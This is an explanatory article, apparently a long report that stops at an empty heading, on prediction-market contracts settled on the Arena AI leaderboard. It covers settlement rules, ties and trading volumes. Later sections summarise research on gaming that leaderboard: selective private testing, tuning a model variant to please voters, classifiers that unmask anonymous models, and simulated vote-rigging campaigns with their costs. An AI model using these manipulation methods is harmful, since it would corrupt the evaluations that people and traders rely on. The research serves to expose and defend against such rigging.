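# Polymarket and Kalshi markets on the best AI model and on AGI announcements

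## How the leaderboard markets are written and settled

Polymarket and Kalshi are online exchanges where people trade event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Most of the trading is unrelated to AI, but both exchanges list contracts on which company or model will rank first on a public leaderboard on a set date. Both also list contracts on whether OpenAI or another company will announce that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks, with no agreed test). Defenders of these markets point out that each contract names a public source for settling the outcome, so nobody has to argue over which model is really best. Critics reply that the source may measure something other than what the contract's title describes, and that people with a stake in the result can influence it. Much of this dispute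 depends on the contracts' exact wording.

The price of a contract is also a forecast. A trader who thinks an event has a 30% chance should buy Yes below 30 cents and sell above it, so the price tends to settle near the traders' joint estimate, called the implied probability. Prices are only a rough guide to that estimate. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* page, Yes on a valuation of $1.50 to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, a total of 105.6 cents for a pair certain to pay exactly $1. An offer to sell No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to a bid of 62.7 cents for Yes. The page's headline figure, 65.5%, was the midpoint between that bid and the 68.3-cent asking price, so nobody could buy at it. Prices are even less reliable as forecasts when there is little or no trading. In late July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model* page listed Google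 at 12 cents to lead at the end of December, on about $1,400 of trading, and "Company B", a placeholder with no trades, at 50 cents.

Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and sends US customers to a separate American site, which it opened to a small group of testers in November 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders then fell out over whether that soft launch counted as going "live", because a Polymarket contract depended on it. (Polymarket's procedure for such disputes matters more for the AGI contracts.)

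### How Arena produces a ranking

Both exchanges settle their "best AI model" markets on Arena, the website earlier called LMSYS Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* page notes for one of its boards. If A and B are the scores of two models, then

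P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Arena fits all the scores at once, choosing the set that makes the votes it collected most likely. Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of votes. A model 11 points ahead should win about 51.6% of decisive votes against its rival, from 1/(1 + 10^(−11/400)). Leads at the top of the board are often about this size.

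Such small leads are hard to measure. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes. In the mid-November table from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,262 votes. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had 1,520 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,193 votes.

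Rank (UB), short for upper bound, takes these margins into account. A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models whose scores are statistically higher, meaning that the bottom of their interval is above the top of that model's interval. Carbon's interval runs from 1,517 to 1,537, Argon's from 1,515 to 1,525, and that of a third Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, from 1,504 to 1,522. These intervals all overlap, so on these figures all three models have a Rank (UB) of 1. Meta's Muse Wonder scores 1,511 plus or minus 6, so its interval ends at 1,517, where Carbon's begins, and its rank depends on decimals that the table rounds away. The interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ends at 1,512, which is below Carbon's and Argon's intervals but within Neon's, so its Rank (UB) is 3.

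The leaderboard used to show ties of this kind as shared ranks. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* gave rank 1 to both Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,451 points, and a version of Claude Opus 4.1, with 1,446. On 22 November 2026, the text board of Arena (2026) numbered the models consecutively, with Neon third and Muse Wonder fourth although both showed 1,512.

Voters tend to like long, well-formatted answers, and the leaderboard has a setting called style control that adjusts the scores to remove the estimated effect of this preference. LMSYS (2024) introduced it with four measures: the length of the answer and its counts of headers, bold passages and lists. These enter the Bradley-Terry fit as extra variables, so that part of a win can be attributed to presentation and the rest to the model. Arena leaves style control on by default, but the main markets use the board with it off.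 Carbon led Argon by 7 points on the default board on 22 November and by 11 points with style control off two days later, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), a page from a site that tracks prediction markets.

Arena also revises its methods while contracts are running. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began to give more weight to battles between rarely sampled models, which widened the error margins and produced more ties. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. It found that users in those chats favored both the answer on the left and models from the company they had already been talking to, so it added terms to the statistical fit to correct for these biases. It warned that adding older votes of this kind would shift some scores slightly. A contract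 bought months ahead still settles on what the leaderboard page shows at a set minute, whatever method Arena uses by then.

### Kalshi's two contracts

Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract pays if a given company has the top-ranked model, by Rank (UB), at any one of Kalshi's daily leaderboard checks. Kalshi makes these checks at 10 a.m. Eastern Time every day between listing and a final date. Several companies can therefore win in the same year, and their prices need not add up to 100%. Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* listing for 2026 had OpenAI at 51%, Meta at 28% and xAI at 23%.

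Under the tie clause, the contract pays nothing for a day on which the company's model ties with another. Since Rank (UB) treats overlapping intervals as ties, a company could have the highest score on the board for weeks without a payout. Read literally, the clause also covers ties between a company's own models, so it would have denied Google a payout on the November figures, when Carbon tied with Argon. The short rules on the Solflare listing mention a "#1 ranked AI model" but not ties.

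Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract names one model, such as "Gemini-Exp-1206", and Kalshi checks the leaderboard once, at 10 a.m. on the chosen date. The model must be first by Rank (UB). Ties go to the model with the higher Arena score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. If Arena renames a model, the contract still applies to it under the new name. Kalshi ignores any later revision to the leaderboard, and if it cannot determine a value, it decides the payouts under its own rulebook.

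The first step of this procedure does not change which model wins. No model can be statistically higher than the one with the highest score, so the highest scorer always has a Rank (UB) of 1, and any other model sharing that rank loses on score. TOPMODEL therefore pays on the highest score regardless of error margins, whereas those margins are decisive in TOPAI. The TOPMODEL terms do not mention style control, but DeFi Rate lists it as off for the December 2026 market.

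### Polymarket's changing rules

Polymarket asks which company owns the leading model and checks the leaderboard at noon Eastern Time, two hours after Kalshi. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* page reproduces the October 2025 rules, under which the company with the highest Arena score with style control off won, and ties went to the company whose name came first alphabetically. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* page shows that a December 2025 market used the default board, with style control on. A casual reader could not tell from the words "best" and "top" in the titles which scores applied.

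In February 2026 the rules still ordered models by score first, at least in a sister market on the third-best model, preserved on Accrue's *Will Company E have the third-best AI model* page. The rules for the end of 2026 start with rank. In the copy on Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* page, ties on rank go to the higher score, "including any underlying, unrounded, granular values", and any remaining ties are settled alphabetically. The switch to rank should hardly matter for first place, for the same reason as at Kalshi. The phrase about unrounded values matters more, because Arena shows only whole numbers. Under the older wording, two models that both showed 1,512 might have been ordered alphabetically even if one was a fraction ahead.

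Polymarket's December 2026 rules, as DeFi Rate summarizes them, also exclude models marked AutoEval, a label Arena introduced on 30 July 2026 for models too new to have enough human votes. According to Arena's *AutoEval scores* page, Arena trained a reward model on millions of past votes to predict which answer people would prefer. Arena has the new model answer a sample of real prompts that other models have already answered, and the reward model predicts the winner of each pair. Arena adds these predicted votes to the human votes on other models and calculates scores as usual. Once enough people have voted on the new model, Arena updates its score.

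AutoEval is quite accurate, but its errors could cost traders money if they affected first place. In Arena's test on more than 40 models, it picked the better of two over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when the gap exceeded 15. On 24 November the gap between first and second was 11 points. The exclusion prevents an automated estimate for a day-old model from settling a market worth millions, but it also means that a company that releases a strong model on 30 December may get no credit for it on the 31st. Kalshi's TOPMODEL terms contain no such exclusion, which is another reason the two exchanges could settle differently.

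If the leaderboard is offline at noon, Polymarket uses the first check after it returns. Its rule for a permanent disappearance has varied. Both the October 2025 rules and the Polymarket Explorer copy for the end of 2026 call for "another resolution source" without naming one. Under the December rules that DeFi Rate describes, the market resolves to "Other", so everyone holding Yes on a named company loses. Arena is unlikely to disappear in any given month, but if it did, under the vaguer rule someone would have to choose a new source after traders had placed their bets.

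### One leaderboard, different payouts

On 24 November 2026, DeFi Rate recorded scores of 1,539 for Carbon, 1,528 for Argon and 1,523 for Neon with style control off. If those had been the scores at settlement, Polymarket would have paid on Google and Kalshi on Carbon. If Neon, also a Google model, had gained 17 points and passed Carbon just before the checks, the Google contract would still have paid, but the Carbon contract would have been worthless. If Neon had passed Carbon at 11 a.m., both contracts would have paid, because Kalshi would already have checked the scores. A position on Google is therefore safer than a position on any one Google model, and it should cost more.

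The remaining differences appear when companies tie. For example, Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 could be the two leaders, with overlapping intervals. In mid-November, Opus 5.5 had 18,286 votes and Carbon had 4,262. Opus 5.5 was also released a month earlier.

| Rules | Carbon 1,539, Opus 5.5 1,535 | Both show 1,539, Carbon ahead by a fraction | Exactly equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi TOPAI | Neither company | Neither company | Neither company |
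| Kalshi TOPMODEL | Carbon | Opus 5.5 on votes, if Kalshi uses the printed scores | Opus 5.5 on votes |
| Polymarket, October 2025 | Google | Anthropic by alphabet, if Polymarket uses the printed scores | Anthropic by alphabet |
| Polymarket, December 2026 | Google | Google on the unrounded score | Anthropic by alphabet |

The case in the middle column is plausible, because Neon and Muse Wonder had the same score on the default board that week. They were third and fourth, but Polymarket has also run markets on third place.

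### Winners and volumes since August 2025

DeFi Rate compiled the monthly results from the exchanges' data feeds. Its Polymarket totals match those on Accrue's October 2025 page and on Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November* page for November 2025.

| Month | Kalshi result | Kalshi volume | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro | $291,000 | Google | $7.5M |
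| Sep 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro | $92,000 | Google | $2.9M |
| Oct 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro | $279,000 | Google | $4.7M |
| Nov 2025 | gemini-3-pro | $810,000 | Google | $7.5M |
| Dec 2025 | gemini-3-pro | $471,000 | Google | $36.3M |
| Jan 2026 | gemini-3-pro | $1.54M | Google | $29.0M |
| Feb 2026 | claude-opus-4-6 | $3.23M | Anthropic | $22.5M |
| Mar 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $559,000 | Anthropic | $16.2M |
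| Apr 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $1.41M | Anthropic | $21.1M |
| May 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $905,000 | Anthropic | $11.9M |
| Jun 2026 | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $56,000 | Anthropic | $22.3M |
| Jul 2026 | All listed contracts No | $1.69M | Anthropic | $8.2M |
| Aug 2026 | claude-opus-5-max | $155,000 | Anthropic | $3.3M |
| Sep 2026 | All listed contracts No | $254,000 | Anthropic | $4.2M |
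| Oct 2026 | All listed contracts No | $97,000 | Google | $4.2M |

Only two companies have won, Anthropic eight times and Google seven. Over the fifteen months, trading volume was about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi, though the two count volume differently. Neither total is a good measure of how hard people had thought about the leaders. In October 2025, for example, Polymarket's busiest contract was on Microsoft, which did not win, with $1.1 million traded, compared with $417,000 on the winner, Google.

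In July, September and October 2026, every model that Kalshi had listed lost, probably because the winning models were released so late. Arena's changelog shows that Claude Opus 5 joined the text board on 27 July and Claude Opus 5.5 on 25 September. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Carbon went live on 29 October. Each arrived within a week of settlement, so a list of named models drawn up earlier in the month could easily have missed it. On Polymarket, a late release counts for its company. Anthropic won the September market there, but it was close. Arena added Argon to the text board on 30 September, the day of the check, and 杨 says it overtook Opus 5.5 about a day later.

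Early prices were a poor guide to some of these results. In December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, but Anthropic won both. These two misses do not show that the prices were unreasonable, especially since both came from the same run of Anthropic wins. Traders did better closer to the date. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that Google stood at 70% and Anthropic at 23% on 13 October 2026. Google won the October market.

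On 24 November, six days before the next check, Google was at 97.25% on Polymarket and Anthropic was at 1.45%. At that price, a buyer of Google risked 97.25 cents to gain 2.75 cents, before fees. DeFi Rate's table of results ends with October. For December it showed no prices on Kalshi or on Polymarket's US site, and Polymarket's main site had not yet listed its monthly market.

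## Does first place on Arena show which company has the best model?

Arena has strengths as a way to settle bets. Kalshi and Polymarket don't have to judge for themselves which model is better. Voting is blind, so a famous name should not sway voters. Voters also bring their own questions, so a model can't win just by memorizing a fixed set of answers. Arena also collects many votes. In mid-November 2026, IT之家 listed 84,188 for Claude Opus 4.6 alone.

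In August 2025, Kalshi spokesperson Jack Such said that its markets were a "source of truth" on the likelihood of all events, "including AI model progress", according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*. Kalshi traders then gave Gemini a 58% chance of leading at the end of the year, ChatGPT 19%, Grok 17% and Claude 2%. Google finished first that December, so these odds were a reasonable forecast of the leaderboard. Whether they were also a forecast of AI progress depends on what first place means. The same article mentioned that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, had called Claude the favorite of business customers.

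First place on Arena may not show which company has the best model, for two reasons. Companies may be able to game the leaderboard by raising their scores without building better models. Even if none do, voters may reward the wrong things or ask questions that do not test what most people mean by "best".

### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) made the most detailed case that companies were gaming Arena. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they began investigating after one of their own models seemed to appear in too few battles. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

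The paper's main finding concerned private testing, in which a company tries unreleased variants on Arena under hidden names before choosing which to release. The researchers looked for these variants by collecting about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They attributed another 16 to Meta on Arena's separate board for image questions. The method is approximate because models can be wrong about who trained them. For example, some of Arena's own experimental systems called themselves ChatGPT.

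Arena denied favoring anyone, saying that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before their study, and that they found no private models from academic labs. They concluded that only some developers had known they could test models privately.

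The option to choose matters because Arena scores are partly luck. If a company tests several variants and publishes only the best result, that result will on average be too high, even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary of their findings and about 50 points from twenty in their description of the simulation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27. Arena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily and that it determined the answer, and the two figures tend to support that objection.

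The researchers also ran a test on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena answered that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points on each score. This is true, but it does not rebut the argument, because a company that can choose among its scores benefits from this kind of error. The gap between the two different versions was 38 points. If Arena's margins are 95% intervals, the margin of error on that gap is about 34 points, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

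### How much does choosing the best variant help?

Much of the disagreement is about whether the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,000 votes give. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the winner looks about 15 points better than it is. New votes reduce this excess. If Arena keeps the test votes in the calculation, the excess halves when the model has twice as many votes and falls to 1.5 points when it has ten times as many.

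If the variants really differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points between their true scores, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 34 points above the average variant. About 7 of those points are luck and will fade, but the rest will remain because voters prefer that variant.

Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The margins in IT之家's table imply a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high by chance. Arena's estimate is therefore close to what luck alone would produce, which fits the first case. Arena doesn't consider a lasting gain a distortion, because it believes private testing helps companies find their best models, as a good benchmark should.

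Even 11 points could decide a market, since Carbon led Argon by only 11 on 24 November. The advantage is also largest just after a release, when three of the 2026 markets settled. Luck did not necessarily decide them, though. In October, for example, Google was already ahead with Argon when Carbon arrived.

The lasting gains are harder to judge. One example is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025. According to Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, Meta tuned a version of the model to do well on Arena. When asked what time it was, this version gave a long reply full of bullet points, bold text and emojis that did not answer the question. Meta released a different version to the public. Voters may have sincerely preferred the Arena version's answers, in which case more votes would not have corrected the score. If that version had come first, a contract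 on the "best" model would have paid out on a model that customers could not get.

### Who gets the data

Companies can also train on data from Arena. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt that users send to it, while one whose model is hosted by someone else can request only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

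Arena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. It also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which had 40.9% of the data by Arena's count. The revised paper attributes 29.7% of the data to models with downloadable weights and 8.9% to fully open-source ones, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

To measure how much the data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, each on a different mixture of training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and had an AI model judge the answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a check, they also tested the copies on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

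| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge fell slightly. Arena objected that no human had voted in this experiment. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation is across ordinary models, and a model trained for the test might not gain as much with real voters. The experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data improves a model's results on Arena, but it doesn't show by how much. Repeated questions would add to the benefit, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

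Another complaint was that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models. Their old results still count, although users' questions have changed. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total to nearly half in under two years. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others. This matters most for older models further down the list, and less for a market on first place.

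Singh and colleagues proposed five reforms:

- Arena should publish every score, including those of private variants, with no option to withdraw one.
- It should cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company at a time.
- It should retire open and proprietary models at equal rates.
- It should choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores, and not to favor large companies' models.
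- It should list every model that it removes.

Arena accepted parts of this. It promised to label retired models and to state explicitly that every company may test several variants. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would also mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, despite the 15-point excess in the example above. Arena did not agree to publish the scores of variants that companies chose not to release, the reform the researchers considered most urgent. In 2025 it said it had been waiting for 2,000 votes before announcing privately tested models, while its 2026 policy sets a general minimum of 1,000.

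In their slides for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, Singh, Nan and colleagues repeated all their main findings, including the test with identical copies, but not the 100-point figure.

### What voters reward

Surge AI's criticism would apply even if every company behaved perfectly. Surge reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Careful judges also split almost evenly when two answers are about equally good, so that figure is weaker evidence of bad voting than it may seem. Surge's examples are more troubling. In one, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. In another, the voter preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene over one that placed it correctly.

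Careless voting alone would not ruin the ranking. If a model would win 60% of votes from careful voters against a rival, but half the voters choose at random, it will win 55%, and its lead will shrink from about 70 points to about 35. Shared tastes are a bigger problem. If most voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain correct one, more votes will make the ranking more precise without correcting it. Style control does not adjust for confidence, and the main markets are settled on rankings with it turned off.

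Other rankings produce different winners. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version on 27 October 2026, it ranked Argon sixth, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Argon was then first on Arena. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon first with 59 points, and the two rankings agreed for a while. Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which is first with 65 points on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page.

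The table compares these scores with those on two of Arena's own boards in mid-November. Some entries use different settings for how long the model reasons.

| Model | Arena, text | Arena, front-end coding | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 (1st) | 1,769 (4th) | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 (2nd) | Outside top ten | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,506 (5th) | 1,819 (2nd) | 58 |
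| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,503 (7th) | 1,824 (1st) | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Outside top ten | 1,764 (7th) | 57 |

Arena's users prefer Fable 5.2 when judging web pages and Carbon when judging ordinary answers. Carbon's 24-point lead on ordinary answers means it should win only about 53% of decisive votes between the two. Fable 5.2 also leads Arena's agent board, which covers longer tasks done with tools, by 27.4% to 19.1% on that board's measure of improvement.

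Much of the difference probably comes from what people ask on Arena. In 2025 Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, and Singh and colleagues noted that one sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes a test that simulates office projects lasting several weeks and involving thousands of files. A model could easily rank higher on one and lower on the other. Even after reading both rankings, a buyer could reasonably prefer Carbon, because Fable 5.2 took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the index, and its price per token is four times Carbon's.

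Polymarket's 97% for Google in late November was therefore a reasonable forecast of Arena's text leaderboard. Anyone who took it to mean that Google was almost certainly ahead in AI would have been badly misled.

Every organization in this dispute has a stake in it. Surge says that the venture capital firm a16z invested $100 million in Arena at a valuation of $600 million. Arena doesn't rank a16z, but it relies on the companies it does rank for access to their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the largest. Artificial Analysis has similar ties. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), it helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Fable 5.1 before release and then ranked the model first. Surge created one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, so it benefits if people turn from votes to expert evaluation.

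### A market without voters

Kalshi also runs a market based on test scores rather than votes. Under the terms in Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, it pays on the company with the highest "Coding Average" on LiveBench, a public set of tests, at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date. If companies tie for first, the market splits the dollar among them, so in a three-way tie Yes pays 33 cents on each and No pays 67. For ties, a similar market on Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* page gave the whole payout to the company that came first alphabetically.

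*LiveBench* describes a benchmark designed to avoid both human and AI judges. Its questions come from recent material and are updated often, and a program scores the answers against known solutions. Sounding confident or looking tidy therefore doesn't raise an answer's score, and outsiders have no votes to rig. A model's score also doesn't depend on how often a website shows it to users.

Other objections remain. A company can still test many variants and release the one that does best, and it may not even need LiveBench's help, because the questions are public. The score is also narrow. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), the Coding Average covers only generating and completing code, which is much less than a programmer's job. Yet the contract's page on Robinhood, *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, has a title as broad as those of the Arena markets.

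LiveBench also has a conflict of interest. The AI company Abacus.AI sponsored *LiveBench* (2025), and in August 2026 an Abacus.AI model ranked fifth on the Coding Average with 82.47 points, while Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 85.99. Kalshi had listed contracts on nine companies for the end of the year, but not on Abacus.AI. If Abacus.AI or any other unlisted company had finished first, Yes would have paid nothing on all nine. 商傳媒 reported that a panel of eight forecasters put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. The panel gave Anthropic a 35% chance, while traders were paying almost 60 cents for Yes on Anthropic.

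## Can traders or insiders move or foresee the result?

Anyone who bets on the Arena leaderboard can also vote on it, so a trader could try to push a model up or down before the check. Employees of AI companies and of Arena may also know things about the next ranking that other traders don't.

### When rigging would pay

Vote rigging makes financial sense if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the payout, exceeds the cost of the votes and the risk of getting caught. Suppose a trader holds 20,000 Yes shares on a company with a 10% chance of finishing first. The shares pay $20,000 if the company wins, so they are worth $2,000 on average. If rigging raises the chance to 40%, they are worth $8,000, a gain of $6,000 before costs, even though the company will probably still lose.

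Castle, which sells bot-detection software, lists three conditions that make such schemes more tempting. When scores are close, a small shift in votes can change the winner. When the check happens at a fixed time, the trader knows how big the gap is and when the votes have to be in. And if nobody corrects the payout later, fake votes only have to stay in the count until the check. Castle profits from worry about bots, but its description fits the Arena markets, which have narrow leads, set check times and, at Kalshi, no allowance for later revisions.

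A small market limits the temptation to influence the result or trade on inside information. In some months Kalshi's contract trades less than $100,000, too little for anyone to build a large position without being noticed, while Polymarket's trades millions.

New models' scores are also easier to move, because the shift from each extra win is roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes a model already has. In mid-November, the same number of rigged votes would have moved the new Gemini 4 Carbon's score about six times as far as Gemini 4 Argon's.

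### What the simulations found

Someone rigging the leaderboard first has to recognize the unnamed models from their answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed that this was easy in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They collected 50 answers to every prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words used. With well-chosen prompts, it could tell most target models from the others more than 95% of the time.

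The researchers then added rigged votes to a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker voted only after spotting the target model and was wrong 5% of the time. The table shows what it took to reach first place.

| Model | Starting rank | Votes it already had | Rigged votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
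| GPT-4o | 3 | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The number of prompts, in the last column, matters more than the number of votes. Arena picks the models in each battle, so the attacker has to send dozens of prompts for every chance to vote on the target. Casting 696 votes therefore takes tens of thousands of prompts, which are much harder to hide than the votes themselves.

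Without any defenses, the attacker's main cost was about $440 for building the classifier. But Arena already used bot protection, rate limits, and checks for malicious users, and it was adding CAPTCHA tests and logins. Huang and colleagues had told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on the response. They estimated that rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt to the attacker's cost, because each prompt would need a new classifier. That is $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. A trader whose chance of winning rose by 30 percentage points would need 330,000 shares to break even.

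That figure applies to outsiders. A company can recognize its own model's answers far more easily, for example by checking them against its records. A patient attacker could also imitate ordinary voters in the other battles. The researchers found that Arena could catch some of these imitators by publishing slightly altered scores, but larger alterations also changed the order of the models. This would be a poor remedy when gaps of a few points decide bets.

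The other ICML study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), tested a way around the shortage of useful battles. With over 190 models on the site, a given model appeared in only about 1% of battles. But Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the target, for instance by lowering a rival just above it. The researchers simulated an attacker who used every battle to help the target, starting from about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models.

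Min and colleagues found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. In an idealized test with 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who used every battle raised the target model by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 for an attacker who voted only in the target's battles. The test assumed that the attacker knew every model's name. The six target models were small open ones, such as Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B-Chat, and none was a contender for first place. A model in the crowded middle of the table can pass several others with a small gain in score. Min and colleagues reported the weakness to Arena in September 2024 and never tried the attack on the live site.

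The most recent study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026), used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to simulate rigged votes and two methods that need no dishonest votes. In one, a company adds copies of other models that its own model tends to beat but its rivals tend to lose to. In the other, users ask only the kinds of questions on which a favored model does well. A Reka model, for example, rose from 33rd to 18th on questions in Hungarian. Each vote in such a campaign could be sincere, so checking for biased voters would not catch it. The researchers knew of no leaderboard that protects against either method.

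They also found that the models in second to fourth place were harder to move than those further down, and that the effort needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. In their data, gains of two or three places took up to 2% of all votes. In the earlier simulation by Huang and colleagues, moving from second to first took 45,000 prompts, or about 2.6% of the total. Arena's text board now has over 5 million votes, so at 2%, a similar gain might take about 100,000. The number could be much lower for a newly released model, which has few votes and may be shown more often.

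This evidence doesn't show how well Arena's current defenses work. Fleisig and colleagues avoided the live rankings for ethical reasons and left testing those defenses to future work. The evidence so far suggests that an outsider would struggle to profit from rigging first place in an ordinary month. A close race involving a new model, with millions of dollars at stake on Polymarket, is a more realistic target.

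### Two suspected cases

In early 2025 a Reddit user claimed to have made $10,000 to $15,000 on Polymarket by voting in bulk on Arena, according to people who read the post. Arena disputed this, saying that its defenses filter out such votes and that an attacker might not notice the filtering. The post then disappeared, reportedly at Arena's request. The writer Gwern Branwen found the denial unconvincing, arguing that the user had given enough detail for Arena to find the votes, yet Arena never said it had blocked them. This is a fair criticism of Arena's reply, but it doesn't show that the votes counted. Nobody has verified the user's claim, and the user could have won by betting on the right company even if the votes had no effect.

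A Kalshi market on music offers better evidence of tampering. In June 2026, traders were betting on whether the singer Malcolm Todd would have a number-one song on Spotify's US chart before the end of the month. They had put the chance at about 2.5%, according to Castle. Then US streams of his song "Earrings" jumped 70% in a day, and the song reached first place. *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026) reported that Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth after Kalshi had already paid out.

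Nobody has proved that the people behind the streams had bet on the song. CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* described the betting as suspicious, but Spotify would not confirm a connection, and Gil found no definitive evidence of one. When Caleb Davies, a trader who follows the music charts, complained to Kalshi, its head of enforcement answered that only Spotify could tell whether bots were involved, and suggested that Kalshi's traders might have been copying those on Polymarket. Davies pointed out that Polymarket's market on that chart did not list Todd.

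The same thing could happen with Arena. Under Kalshi's TOPMODEL terms, a model that led at 10 a.m. because of fake votes would still win if Arena deleted those votes that afternoon. Castle suggests that exchanges delay settlement while the source is still checking for fraud. Traders would have to wait a few days for their money, but that seems worthwhile to remove much of the incentive for fraud.

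### Who knows the result early

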